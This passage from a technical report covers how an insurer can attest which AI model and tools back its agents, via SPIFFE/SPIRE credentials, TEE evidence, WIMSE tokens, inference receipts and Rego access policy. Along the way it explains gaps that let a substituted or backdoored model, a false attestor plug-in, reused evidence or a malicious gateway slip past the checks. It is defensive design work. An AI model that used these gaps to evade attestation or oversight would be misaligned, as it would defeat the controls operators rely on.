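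A stable name would be useful even without old software, because access rules usually depend on the job a workload does. The store of claim documents admits the server that processes claims, and A.1 does the same job as A. With a stable name, the security team reviews A.1 once, whereas putting the digest in the name means that nine service owners each have to approve a hexadecimal string that most can't assess.

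With a stable name, the payment service's owners learn about A.1 only if someone tells them. That is a drawback because they may have set their fraud limits by studying model A's proposals.

### The case for voiding the credential

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) argues that an AI agent's identity should depend on its model and on every tool it can use, and that any change to these should invalidate the agent's credentials until a person or organisation reauthorises it. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write and test code acquires a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its credentials stay valid, so nothing prompts the services that trust it to check it again. Zhou counts SPIFFE among the systems with this gap.

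An obvious objection is that agents change all the time. Zhou replies by separating capabilities from context. The model, the tool definitions and the permissions determine what an agent can do, and they change seldom. Its conversation history, memories and instructions affect what it chooses to do, and they change with every interaction. Only the capabilities go into the credential, an extended X.509 certificate that names the model's provider, identifier and version and includes a hash of the tool list:

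H_cert = SHA-256(sorted list of each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions)

At each access, the verifier hashes the agent's current list and refuses the request if the result differs from H_cert. For a closed-source tool, a hash of the tool's public description replaces the code hash, so the provider could change the code unnoticed.

The checks add little delay. Verifying the certificates took 97 microseconds, and the whole procedure added about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call that typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Most of the added time was spent writing a signed log entry. In a pipeline of five agents making real calls to Claude models, the checks took about 10 milliseconds of a 60-second run, or less than 0.02%. Zhou staged seven attacks on the pipeline, and the system detected all of them, while OAuth and a standard tracing system detected none. It raised no false alarms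 in 90 clean runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.3%.

These results support the argument about tools better than the one about models. In the test of model substitution, the certificate declared Claude Sonnet 4 and the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. The system caught this by comparing model names, so an agent that ran Haiku and reported Sonnet would have passed. Zhou lists model substitution as undetected unless the system also verifies the inference with a TEE, a cryptographic proof or a replay. In a replay, a verifier reruns the declared model on the recorded input and compares the outputs.

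One of the seven attacks did require a replay. The agent returned attacker-controlled text whose similarity to the rerun was 0.00, far below the threshold of 0.85. A difference that large is easy to catch, but the threshold looks too strict for honest use, because repeated answers from Sonnet 4 averaged only 0.823 similarity to each other across Zhou's test prompts.

Replay also gives a weak guarantee against a careful attacker. Let p be the share of prompts on which a substitute model would fail the comparison. It passes n checks on random prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n passes the verifier can conclude with 99% confidence that

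p ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For n = 50, the bound is about 9%. Someone who altered the answer to one claim in a thousand would stay far below it. Zhou also fine-tuned backdoors into three small open models. Replay detected at least 90% of them in every configuration, but those backdoors also changed the models' ordinary answers.

Zhou's requirement is compatible with a stable name, because the certificate holds the agent's identifier and its model in separate fields. The insurer could keep `/inference/claims` and still deny an SVID after an unapproved change. However, an old certificate would work until it expired, and the services would never see the model. Zhou's verifier avoids both problems because it compares the capabilities at every access and can read the model's name.

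### A quantised copy and an emergency rollback

If an engineer quantises model A to 4 bits to save GPU memory, the weight files and their digest change. In the stable-name design, the restarted server gets no SVID until the security team has tested the quantised copy and added an entry for it. This inconveniences the engineer, but it is the right result because quantisation can bring out behaviour that is hidden at full precision. With the digest in the name, the payment service's owners can also decide whether to accept the copy.

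Zhou's certificate might not reflect the change. If the engineer doesn't update the version label, the provider, identifier and version still match. The insurer would have to use the digest as the version, or find the difference by replay.

Suppose A.1 starts approving duplicate claims and the engineer on call wants to roll back to model A. If the name is stable and A's entry is still in place, the engineer restarts the server with A's files, the loader spends a minute or so hashing them, and SPIRE delivers an SVID. Recreating a deleted entry takes only seconds more, because the SPIRE server reloads its entries every five seconds by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and agents synchronise with it just as often.

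With the digest in the name, the rollback works only if all nine services still accept A's old name. If an owner removed that name after the rollout, someone has to reach them at night to restore it. After this happens once, owners will probably leave old names in their rules, so the list of models they accept will keep growing.

Under Zhou's scheme, the agent can return to A's certificate if it is still valid. Otherwise, somebody has to authorise A again. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year at under 100 microseconds each. That figure includes the time to sign but not the time a person takes to decide. To reduce the burden, Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and wildcards that cover a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. Each wildcard allows some changes without voiding the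 credential, which partly defeats the scheme's purpose.

Under every design, keeping A's entry for a quick rollback also lets anyone who can restart the server return it to A, even if the insurer withdrew A because of a security fault. SPIRE lets an administrator set an expiry time on an entry, but SPIFFE describes this as "a data management feature and not a security feature", so the insurer should delete the entry rather than rely on its expiry.

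For most enterprises, a stable name is the better default, with a separate claim about the model for the few services that need one. Putting the model's digest in the name can suit a test environment, where people want to tell models apart and only one or two services connect.

### Adding a model check to SPIRE

SPIFFE lists five built-in workload attestors for SPIRE, the plug-ins that find a process's properties: Docker, Kubernetes, Unix, systemd and Slurm, a job scheduler for computing clusters. None of them reports on a model. The nearest thing is an optional check of container-image signatures, whose settings appear on Go's documentation site, pkg.go.dev. An administrator lists the identities that may sign images and any images that should skip the check. The check doesn't cover the weights, but it is worth using because the serving image contains the loader that will report on them.

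Teleport's tool for checking image signatures already applies the stable-name design to images, because its central service can enforce a signature policy before issuing the SVID.

To do the same for models, the insurer has to write an attestor of its own. According to SPIFFE's *Extend SPIRE*, these plug-ins run on the SPIRE agent and may query other local sources as well as the kernel. The contract on pkg.go.dev is simple. The plug-in examines a given process and returns its selectors. It returns none if the process is of a kind it doesn't handle, and it must report failure if it can't gather them all. The insurer's plug-in could ask the process's loader for fresh hardware evidence, send the evidence to the verifier, and turn a good result into a selector. The registration entry would then look like this:

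```
spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://insurer.example/gpu-nodes \
    -spiffeID spiffe://insurer.example/inference/claims \
    -disableX509SVIDPrefetch \
    -selector k8s:ns:inference \
    -selector k8s:sa:claims-server \
    -selector k8s:container-image:registry.insurer.example/serve@sha256:4c1d... \
    -selector model:digest:sha256:9f3c...    # CUSTOM
```

Only the selector on the last line is custom, and SPIRE can't produce it without the new plug-in. The prefetch option stops the SPIRE agent from obtaining a certificate for this entry before any server has loaded model A. All the listed selectors must match, so the insurer can split the last one into separate selectors for weights, adapter and tokenizer and leave out the system prompt. To accept any combination of two sets of weights and three particular prompts, it needs six entries.

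The plug-in could instead return something like `model:approved-for:claims` when the verifier finds the digest on a signed list. Replacing A with A.1 would then require no change in SPIRE, because the verifier would handle approval. But the certificate's serial number would no longer lead to a digest, so the verifier would have to keep a record of the digest.

Several details can defeat the check:

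- **A leftover entry.** Extra selectors do no harm in SPIRE, so an older entry for the same SPIFFE ID that requires only the namespace and service account will match model B as well. The insurer must delete it.
- **Hashing the volume.** A plug-in that hashes the files on disk is easier to write, but it has the gap that Li and colleagues demonstrated, where the file changes between the check and the load.
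- **Asking too early.** The server has to finish loading the model before it calls the Workload API. Otherwise the plug-in has no digest to return and the server gets no SVID.
- **A false plug-in.** Whoever replaces the plug-in can give model B the credential meant for A. SPIRE can compare the plug-in's program file with a SHA-256 checksum, but the setting is optional.

A more basic limit is that the SPIRE agent does the matching on its own machine, and the SPIRE server never receives the evidence. An attacker who controls the machine can therefore get an SVID for any entry assigned to it, whatever the hardware would have reported. The SPIRE agent also creates the workload's private key, so the key exists outside the server's TEE.

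SPIRE has another route for workloads that its agent can't inspect, which may include a server inside a TEE. Through the Delegated Identity API, a trusted program supplies the selectors, and according to SPIFFE, the agent makes no further checks. The trusted program could therefore impersonate every workload whose SVID it can obtain. *spire-identity-exchange*, documented on pkg.go.dev, uses this API to convert signed tokens into selectors. It has a plug-in for tokens from GitHub's build system, and the insurer could write one for the verifier's attestation results. With the experimental Broker API, the SPIRE agent's own attestors choose the selectors, so the insurer would still need the custom attestor.

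### What a credential composer can add

The entry above controls which workloads get the SVID, but the certificate contains no information about the model. A type of SPIRE server plug-in called a credential composer can customise what goes into an SVID. The only built-in one adds a unique identifier to X.509 certificates. The insurer might hope to write one that adds the model digest.

A composer doesn't receive the selectors that identify the model the attestor found. According to the function definitions on pkg.go.dev, SPIRE passes it the SPIFFE ID, the planned contents of the credential and, for a certificate, the public key. *spire conjur jwtauth*, a working composer on GitHub, adds three claims to a JWT-SVID and derives all three from the SPIFFE ID. A composer could look up `/inference/claims` in the insurer's model registry and add the digest listed there. The signed credential would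 then show which model the insurer intended to run, but people would read it as a measurement of the model actually running.

An inelegant workaround is to use an entry's built-in option to specify a DNS name, which SPIRE includes in the certificate. If A.1's entry specifies `a1.claims-model.insurer.example`, only a server that matched A.1's selector receives a certificate with that name. A full SHA-256 digest won't fit in one part of a DNS name, because it takes 64 hexadecimal characters and the limit is 63. The field is also meant for host names, so other software may treat the value as one.

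Some commercial systems handle this better. Defakto's *Workload Attestation Extension* describes a local program or server-side webhook that adds custom attributes when the system issues an SVID. An administrator can use those attributes in the SPIFFE ID, the X.509 certificate or the JWT, so one extension could support either putting a digest in the SPIFFE ID or keeping the ID stable and putting the digest in a separate field.

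### Attestation before the credential exists

Novak and colleagues address the weakness in SPIRE's handling of keys, though their draft isn't specific to SPIRE or to AI. In their design, attestation happens when a workload obtains its credential. The service that issues credentials is the relying party for the attestation, and every other service keeps checking ordinary credentials. The draft calls those other services "RATS-unaware", after the IETF's remote attestation group.

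The draft offers three modes, because old services expect different things:

| Mode | What the workload creates and attests | What it receives | A use at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key broker | An encryption key pair | An existing private key or shared secret, encrypted to that pair | An old database that accepts one shared key |
| Credential broker | An encryption key pair | An existing certificate with its private key, which arrives encrypted to that pair | A partner that gave the insurer a single certificate |
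| Credential authority, variant 3a | A signing key pair | A new certificate for its public key | Services that check SVIDs |
| Credential authority, variant 3b | An encryption key pair | A new short-lived bearer token, encrypted to that pair | Services behind a gateway that read JWTs |

In both broker modes, copies of the inference server can share one private key, so a thief who extracts it from one copy can impersonate them all. The paper concedes that this is unorthodox but defends it on grounds of scale, since an outside issuer might mistake a burst of several hundred requests for an attack. The insurer has little need to share keys internally, because its own SPIRE server by default signs as many as 500 X.509 requests a second from one address.

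#### Variant 3a, step by step

In variant 3a, the private key never leaves the attested workload. For the insurer's server, with the model digest added to the evidence, it would work like this:

1. The inference server starts in a TEE. Its loader reads model A into protected memory and hashes it.
2. The server generates a signing key pair inside the TEE.
3. The hardware signs evidence that covers the loader's measurement, the model digest and the new public key.
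4. The server sends the issuer a certificate request containing the public key, along with the evidence.
5. The issuer forwards the evidence to the verifier, which compares it with the approved loader and model A's digest and returns an attestation result.
6. The issuer checks that the public key in the request is the one in the evidence. It then signs a certificate for that key with the name `spiffe://insurer.example/inference/claims`.
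7. The server uses the certificate for mutual TLS, as it would use any X.509-SVID.

Step 6 binds the credential to the measured server. If someone on the host machine substitutes their own public key in the request, that key won't match the evidence. Model B in the same TEE would fail at step 5.

The model digest in step 3 is the insurer's addition. Novak and colleagues define the workload as the parts of the software and configuration that attestation covers, and don't specify how to describe a model. An insurer that followed the draft and measured only the loader would issue the same certificate to models A and B.

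The draft adapts an existing protocol, Enrollment over Secure Transport (EST), for its messages. A program outside the TEE, such as the hypervisor, may relay the request and log in to the issuer under its own name. The issuer must not use that login to decide which identity to grant, or a compromised host could use its own login to request the claims server's certificate. The protocol work is unfinished. Variant 3a uses EST's standard enrolment operation, but the broker modes need changes to EST, and the bearer tokens of variant 3b need another protocol or an extension that nobody has chosen yet.

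The issuer also has to fit into the insurer's trust domain. SPIRE can get its signing certificate from a company's existing certificate authority, so the insurer could place SPIRE and the new issuer under one root. The insurer should then let only the new issuer grant the name `/inference/claims`.

### Why old services work, and what they can't learn

The claims agent needs no update under variant 3a. It receives a certificate in the usual format and checks it as usual, using the trust bundle it already has. Only the issuer's requirements for signing change, and the certificate doesn't show them.

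The same certificate therefore gives an old service very little information about the model. It doesn't show whether the server loaded A, A.1 or an approved 4-bit copy, or when anyone last measured the model. If the security team adds a cheaper model to the approved list on Friday, the payment service will accept that model's proposals on Monday, and its logs won't show the change.

An old service can't detect whether attestation took place. While the insurer moves its servers over, SPIRE may still issue certificates for `/inference/claims` through its ordinary path, based on a namespace and a service account. The claims agent can't distinguish those certificates from ones that required attestation, so an attacker would choose the easier path. The protection begins only when the insurer has closed the ordinary path for that name and the last certificate issued through it has expired.

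The certificate can also remain valid after the facts behind it change. Novak and colleagues give the example of a running workload that moves from Germany to France but keeps a credential that places it in Germany. A server that switches models after step 7 would likewise keep its credential, unless the loader refuses to switch models or discards the private key when it switches.

An old service that can match only names can still distinguish coarsely between models. The insurer could create a second name, `/inference/claims-high-value`, and have the issuer grant it only to model A at full precision. The payment service would accept large payments only from that name. This takes one new rule, and the name stays the same when A.1 gets the same approval.

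## Sending model claims alongside the workload's credential

If the insurer can update a service, the caller can present its ordinary credential and attach a second signed statement about the model to the same request. The service then doesn't have to infer the model from the caller's name.

The recipient then needs a way to tell that both statements concern the sender of this request, and that neither comes from another machine.

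In the simplest case, the same process runs the model and makes the request. For example, the inference server, which runs model A in a TEE, might fetch a claim file from the insurer's document store.

### Who signs what

The IETF's WIMSE working group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is writing standards for requests between workloads. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines a certificate for securing connections and an identity token for use inside requests. A WIT-SVID is SPIFFE's form of this token. Reddy and Ritz (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Attestation*, add attestation to requests that carry the token, so each request has three signed parts:

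| Part | Signer | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity token | The identity server, here SPIRE | This public key belongs to `/inference/claims` |
| Proof token | The workload | The sender holds the matching private key and made this token for this address |
| Evidence or an attestation result | The TEE's attestation key signs evidence, and the verifier signs a result | The state of the platform, and how it protects the private key |

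The inference server's request would look like this, with the tokens shortened:

```
GET /claims/48213 HTTP/1.1
Host: documents.insurer.example
Workload-Identity-Token: eyJ...       # SPIRE signs
Authorization: WPT eyJ...             # the inference server signs
Workload-Attestation-Result: eyJ...   # the verifier signs
```

Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026) define the proof token in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*. It holds the target address, an expiry time seconds or minutes away, a hash of the identity token and a random identifier called `jti`. Their August version puts the proof token in the Authorization header, whereas Reddy and Ritz, writing in June, still use an older header named `Workload-Proof-Token`. The change doesn't affect the attestation scheme, but it does affect OAuth, because HTTP allows only one credential in the Authorization header and the request can't also carry an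 ordinary access token there. If a claims handler's authority has to accompany the request, it goes in a separate header, and the proof token includes a hash of it.

### Checking the request

At startup, the inference server generates a key pair inside its TEE and obtains an identity token for the public key. This requires an issuer that will sign a key the workload supplies, as in Novak and colleagues' variant 3a. For each request, the server picks a random `jti`, has the hardware produce evidence with the `jti` as its nonce, and signs the proof token last. In the passport pattern, it also sends the evidence to the verifier and gets a result before it contacts the document store.

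The store works through the parts in order:

1. **Identity token.** It validates SPIRE's signature and the expiry time, then reads the name and the public key.
2. **Proof token.** It verifies the signature with that key and checks the address, the expiry time and the hash of the identity token. It should also reject a `jti` that it has seen before.
3. **Attestation.** If it received a result, it validates the verifier's signature and compares the key and the nonce with those in the other tokens. If it received raw evidence, it sends the evidence, the `jti` and the key to the verifier, which makes both comparisons and returns a result.
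4. **Policy.** It judges the result against its own rules.

Two equalities join the parts:

key in the identity token = key that verifies the proof token = key in the attestation  
`jti` in the proof token = nonce in the attestation

Without comparing the keys, the server could attach a report about another machine, and without checking that the report is fresh, it could attach an old one about itself. The identity token and the attestation result encode the same key in different formats, so a program that compares the raw text would reject every legitimate request.

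A passport's usual advantage is that a workload can reuse one result, but the second equality prevents this. The nonce changes with every proof token, so each request needs new evidence and a new result, and the workload can't make requests while the verifier is down. Campbell and Schwenkschuster allow a workload to reuse a proof for a while after careful analysis. One result could then cover several requests, but the recipient would have to stop rejecting repeated identifiers.

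The nonce also doesn't prove that the evidence is fresh, because the caller chooses it. A server could pick a `jti` at 9:00, collect evidence while model A is loaded, switch to model B, and sign a proof token with the same `jti` at 9:05, and both equalities would still hold. Approved software wouldn't do this, and the private key never leaves the TEE, so the store is relying on the measured code to collect its evidence at the time of the request. A store that doesn't want to rely on that code can limit the age of the result or supply the random number itself, which adds a round trip.

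The proof token can also cover the attestation directly. Its `oth` field lists hashes of other tokens in the request, and Campbell and Schwenkschuster forbid recipients from basing authorisation on additional tokens it doesn't list. Reddy and Ritz don't discuss the field. It would be safest for the inference server to list the attestation header there, which it can do because it signs the proof token last. The store must support this entry, since it has to reject a proof token with entries it doesn't recognise.

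*Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (Liu, Zhu and Jin, 2026) avoids the matching problem by putting the measurements inside the identity token. A service can then apply its policy quickly, without fetching the full evidence. But SPIRE would sign those measurements when it issued the token, so they would be as old as the token. The Liu, Zhu and Jin draft expired in September 2026. The Reddy and Ritz draft is a first version that no working group has adopted, and it is due to expire on 9 December 2026. An enterprise that builds on either will probably have to change its code later.

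### Why headers get past a gateway

The insurer could instead attest the server as part of the TLS connection. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Every TLS session produces a value that nobody can know before the session begins. The caller derives an attestation binder from that value, and the hardware includes the binder in its signed evidence. The recipient can check the binder using the value from its own end of the session. The caller can attest during or after the handshake, and can do so again on a long connection.

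If a gateway between the inference server and the document store terminates the TLS connection to inspect traffic, there are two sessions with different values, one on each side of the gateway. The inference server's evidence contains a binder from its session with the gateway, but the store can only check binders from its own session, so the evidence fails. The gateway could attest itself to the store, but that attestation would cover only the gateway, not the server. Forwarding the server's evidence would also fail, even if the gateway is honest, because the binder is meant to stop anyone from moving evidence between sessions.

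Headers avoid the problem because the gateway reads the HTTP request and forwards it over the new connection. The keys and the nonce are inside the signed tokens, which stay the same whichever connection carries them. Reddy and Ritz require gateways to forward the attestation headers unchanged, and a service that requires attestation refuses a request without them. The insurer should check the gateway's limit on header size, since hardware evidence and its certificates can take up several kilobytes.

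The insurer loses some protection in exchange. An unbroken TLS session protects the whole request, whereas the proof token covers only the other tokens and the address without its query string. A malicious gateway could change a payment in the body from €400 to €4,000, and every signature would remain valid. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that their token gives no protection against an actively malicious intermediary. Reddy and Ritz's headers also work with WIMSE's alternative to the proof token, HTTP message signatures, which can cover a digest of the body. The payment service should require message signatures that cover this digest.

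### Adding the model to the evidence

Nothing so far identifies model A. Reddy and Ritz attest the platform and the key. The evidence must contain the workload's public key and describe how the hardware protects the private key. The platform's measurements may also identify the loader, but model B in the same loader would pass every check above.

The insurer can close this gap by putting the model digest into the same evidence as the key and the nonce. The loader already hashes a random number, the model digest and a TLS key into the 64-byte field of an Intel TDX report. For requests that travel through a gateway, it would use the `jti` and the key from the identity token instead:

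report field = SHA-512(`jti` ‖ model digest ‖ public key)

Each value needs a fixed length or a length prefix so that different inputs can't concatenate to the same string. The verifier recomputes the hash, checks the digest against its approved list, and copies the digest into the signed result.

The result also needs a standard field for the digest. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is the IETF's general format for attestation claims, and *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) adds fields for AI. These include a model identifier, a hash of the weights and architecture, a hash of the network's computational graph, an identifier for the training data, and lists of the agent's capabilities and permitted APIs. If an agent uses several models, each model gets a nested entry with its own identifier and hash.

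With those fields, the verifier's result for the inference server could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://verifier.insurer.example",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "eat_nonce": "Rk3v...",                       # same as jti in the proof token
  "ear_verified_attester_key": "MFkwEwYH...",   # same key as in the identity token
  "ai_model_id": "urn:uuid:7c9e...",
  "ai_model_hash": { "alg": "SHA-256", "hash": "nzw..." }
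}
```

This layout is a simplified illustration, and no draft defines the combination. The SPIFFE ID doesn't appear because the identity token already links the key to it. The hash is model A's digest, `9f3c...`, in the base64url encoding that the profile uses for JSON, so a log search for `9f3c` won't find it.

The profile has no field for an adapter, a tokenizer or a system prompt, although Messous and colleagues mention prompts and tools as possible later additions. The insurer could define the hash as covering a manifest of the weights, adapter and tokenizer, but it would have to tell every recipient that it had done so. The profile also has no field of its own that ties the model to the workload's key, so the insurer has to add one, as in the token above. Implementers who use the binary encoding should check the algorithm numbers, because Messous and colleagues give −44 for SHA-384,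 whereas the registry they cite assigns that number to SHA-512.

They rightly say that a trusted parent, such as the software that controls the TEE, should measure the model and report its hash, so that the agent doesn't report on itself. They also recommend hashing the model file, as the insurer's loader already does, rather than the tensors in memory.

### Receipts for individual answers

The token above identifies the model that the caller has loaded. It doesn't tie the model to any particular answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a receipt that the inference server signs after each answer. The main fields are:

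- the model's name, version and hash, with an optional field for how the server computed the hash
- hashes of the request and the response
- a hash of the hardware's attestation document, and a copy of its measurements
- an optional nonce from the party that will check the receipt

A typical receipt is under one kilobyte. Its signature shows only that the server stated the values in it, so Tsyrulnikov sorts them by how a recipient can confirm them. The recipient can compare the model hash with a known one and recompute the response hash from the response. It must check the measurements against the attestation document. It can't confirm the model's name or version, or the server's clock.

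Even a correct receipt doesn't prove that the model computed that response for that request. The recipient has to trust the server's code for that, so it needs to know that the signing key belongs to an approved loader. The hardware must therefore include the receipt key in its attestation document. On Intel TDX, a receipt can omit the registers that identify the application, so a recipient that doesn't require them may confirm the platform without confirming the loader.

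The receipt can't use the key equality from the WIMSE scheme, because Tsyrulnikov forbids using the receipt key for anything else, including tokens. This rule is meant to stop someone from passing off a signature from one protocol as a signature from another. The proof token is signed, so the inference server needs a second key for it. The hardware can cover both keys in one report to show that they belong to the same server. Tsyrulnikov's TDX construction already combines the receipt key with a transport key in this way.

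The format is at an early stage. The reference implementation enforces the full link between receipt and hardware only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which Tsyrulnikov tested on a machine type without a GPU. On TDX, the hardware reports are still split in a way that doesn't count as proof of the answer's origin under the draft. A receipt also covers only the CPU's TEE, so the insurer would have to check the GPU reports for model A separately.

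### DigiCert's agent passport

The certificate authority DigiCert offers a credential called an agent passport. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* describes it as a signed document that an agent receives with its SVID. The passport has layers for identity, policy, lineage and ownership. The lineage layer contains the model's provenance and a receipt from the hardware attestation, so the agent can carry the proof with it.

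The product's own documents include less about the model. DigiCert's datasheet *AI Agent Trust* lists fields mostly for permissions (approved systems, operations, environments and data classes), along with a named owner, but no model digest. DigiCert's *The New Trust Architecture for AI* (2026) describes the passport as a means of authorisation and puts model attestation in a separate layer. A buyer who needs a model claim should ask to see a digest in a passport that DigiCert has issued.

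The buyer should also ask whether the passport identifies the agent's key or only its SPIFFE ID. If it identifies only the ID, it could accompany any credential issued for that ID. Because the issuer signs the passport along with the SVID, the model claim would describe the agent as it was at signing, however many requests follow.

In a deployment log in Trzupek's slides, DigiCert's system put a hash from one TDX register, RTMR0, into a 90-day certificate. Tsyrulnikov classes RTMR0 as a platform measurement, so the hash wouldn't identify the model. Trzupek acknowledges that the field still lacks standard reference values for weights and adapters.

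| | EAT profile for AI agents | Attested Inference Receipt | DigiCert's agent passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The models an agent uses | One answer from one model | What an agent may do, and who is responsible |
| Model fields | Identifier, hashes, training data | Name, version, hash | Provenance in the slides, no digest in the datasheet |
| Signer | The attester, or the verifier for a result | The inference server, inside its TEE | An issuer in the enterprise's trust domain |
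| When the signer makes it | When it collects or judges evidence | After each answer | With the SVID |
| Link to the caller's key | The enterprise must add one | Only through a hardware report that covers both keys | To the workload identity |
| Status in December 2026 | Individual draft, expired in August | Individual draft with a demonstration implementation | Product in preview |

The EAT fields inside a WIMSE attestation result are the best fit for a process that runs its own model, because the result already contains the key and the nonce. The receipt becomes useful when the model runs elsewhere.

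### When the agent doesn't run the model

The insurer's claims agent is an ordinary program with no model weights. It sends a prompt to a model gateway, which chooses an inference server and forwards the prompt. Model A returns a proposed action, such as setting the payment on claim 48213 to €400. The agent then writes that figure to the claims database.

The database receives the agent's identity token and proof token, and possibly evidence about the agent's platform. Even if all of this is valid, it doesn't describe the machine that ran the model. The agent could forward the inference server's attestation result, but that result contains the inference server's key rather than the agent's, so the first equality fails. The database correctly refuses the request, because otherwise any agent could present model A's attestation as its own.

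The agent could instead name model A in its own evidence, using the EAT profile. Its hardware can measure the agent's code and configuration, which show which model it should call. If the gateway sends the prompt to model B because model A is busy, the agent's evidence stays the same, as would its passport if it had one.

The database needs a statement, signed by the inference server, that ties model A to this particular answer. The agent must then tie that statement to its database request. When Sharif wrote the IETF draft on the model lifecycle, no production system signed individual outputs in a way that connected them to a model version. With Tsyrulnikov's receipt, the insurer could build the link as follows:

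1. The database gives the agent a random nonce and records which agent received it.
2. The agent sends its prompt and the nonce to the gateway, which forwards both.
3. The inference server runs model A. It signs a receipt containing A's digest, the nonce, and the hashes of the request and response.
4. The agent sends its update to the database with its identity token, the receipt and a copy of the response. Its proof token lists the receipt's hash in the `oth` field.
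5. The database checks the agent's two tokens. It verifies the receipt's signature and confirms through the hardware's attestation document that the signing key belongs to an approved loader.
6. It compares the digest with model A's, the nonce with the one it gave this agent, and the response's hash with the one in the receipt. Finally, it checks that the response really proposes €400 for claim 48213.

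Tsyrulnikov doesn't define how a receipt travels, so the insurer has to choose a header name and configure the database to read it. The nonce adds a round trip before the prompt. To avoid the round trip, the database could record each receipt's unique identifier and accept each receipt only once, within a short time. But a receipt doesn't identify the agent it was meant for, so another agent that obtained an unused receipt could present it first.

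The gateway can break the link in normal operation. Many gateways add a system prompt, change the model's name or convert the answer to another format. The inference server hashes the bytes it handled, so the agent's copies would no longer match those hashes. To preserve the link, the gateway must either pass requests and responses through unchanged or sign a further statement that connects the original bytes to the altered ones. If it signs a statement, the database has to trust the gateway's code too.

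A valid receipt shows that model A produced the text, but not that the proposal was the model's own judgement. A compromised agent could ask model A to repeat "set the payment to €40,000" and get a genuine receipt for it. The request's hash would let an auditor check the prompt later, if someone kept the prompt. An agent might also consult model B first and paste its reasoning into the final prompt. Tsyrulnikov's first version covers a single answer and can't link the receipts of several steps, although a later version might.

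If the agent runs in a TEE, the database can use Reddy and Ritz's evidence about the agent to confirm that approved code wrote the prompt. The receipt lets the database confirm which model answered. For a payment, the database should require both the evidence and the receipt.

For less sensitive updates, the insurer could have the agent check the receipts. The database would then require only evidence that the agent runs approved code, and that code would reject any answer without a valid receipt from model A. This keeps receipts and model responses out of requests to the database, which helps protect privacy because the responses may contain claimants' details. However, the database's owners must review the agent's code initially and whenever the claims team changes it.

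## Using both proofs to decide access

When the claims agent asks for a payment, the insurer's payment service may hold several signed statements: the agent's identity token, an access token that a claims handler delegated to the agent, the inference server's receipt for the answer, and the verifier's result for that server. The service should approve the payment only if every required check passes, so that good evidence about the model can't make up for a missing delegation, or the reverse. AWS's security guidance likewise treats AI-specific controls as additions to ordinary security, not replacements for it.

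### Four conditions for a payment

allow = workload permitted ∧ delegation covers the action ∧ model approved for the action ∧ model evidence recent enough

Suppose the agent, `spiffe://insurer.example/agents/claims`, asks to pay €400 on claim 48213.

- **Workload.** The agent's SPIFFE ID must be on the payment service's list.
- **Delegation.** A handler must have authorised this agent to settle this claim, up to at least €400. The SPIFFE ID can't carry that information, because one agent may work for many people at once, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) points out.
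- **Model.** Approval depends on the action. The insurer might trust model A with payments up to €5,000 and the newer A.1 with only €1,000 until it has a track record.
- **Recency.** The age runs from the moment the hardware signed the evidence. If it ran from the verifier's signature, a new signature could make old evidence look fresh.

A policy engine evaluates such rules outside the application, so the security team can change a limit without touching the payment service's code. In Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, the policy could be:

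```
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    workload_permitted
    delegation_covers
    model_approved
    evidence_recent
}

workload_permitted if input.workload == "spiffe://insurer.example/agents/claims"

delegation_covers if {
    input.delegation.agent == input.workload
    input.claim in input.delegation.claims
    input.amount <= input.delegation.max_amount
}

model_approved if input.amount <= data.payment_limit[input.model.digest]

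evidence_recent if {
    age := input.now - input.model.measured_at
    age >= 0
    age <= max_age
}

max_age := 600 if { input.amount <= 1000 } else := 60    # seconds
```

The table `data.payment_limit` maps model A's digest to 5,000 and A.1's to 1,000. If a request has no digest, the model condition is undefined in Rego, so the default of `false` applies. The policy doesn't check signatures, so the payment service must first verify the tokens and match their keys, then pass on only the values it has verified. If it copied the digest from an unchecked header, any caller could claim to be using model A.

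In the table below, the handler's delegation covers claim 48213 up to €4,000.

| SVID | Payment | Model result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | €400 on 48213 | Model A, 2 minutes old | Pay |
| Valid | €400 on 48213 | Model B, 2 minutes old | Refuse and alert the security team |
| Valid | €3,000 on 48213 | Model A.1, 30 seconds old | Refuse and send the claim to the handler |
| Valid | €400 on 48213 | Model A, 3 hours old | Refuse and request fresh evidence |
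| Valid | €400 on 48213 | None | Refuse |
| Valid | €400 on 48213 | Model A, but for a different key from the one that signed the receipt | Refuse and alert the security team |
| Valid | €400 on 51077 | Model A, 2 minutes old | Refuse, because the delegation doesn't cover this claim |
| Expired | €400 on 48213 | Model A, 2 minutes old | Refuse until the agent renews its SVID |

The service has to refuse a request with a missing attestation result just as it refuses one with a wrong result. Otherwise, anyone running model B could get access by leaving the result out. The service should also log the reason for each refusal, because stale evidence usually requires only a retry, while model B running under a valid credential requires an investigation.

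### How much the model condition adds

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated a system that adds conditions like these one at a time. Their federation has eight organisations, each with five agents and its own certificate authority. The organisations exchange public keys and share no root authority. A checkpoint outside the language model applies four sets of checks that can block a request:

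- **Identity:** the caller signed the request with its own key.
- **Trust:** a member of the federation issued the caller's certificate, which is in date and not revoked.
- **Attestation:** the agent's model, a pinned tool and the hash of its system prompt match the approved versions.
- **Policy:** each database read or write follows fixed rules, such as no writing to another organisation's records.

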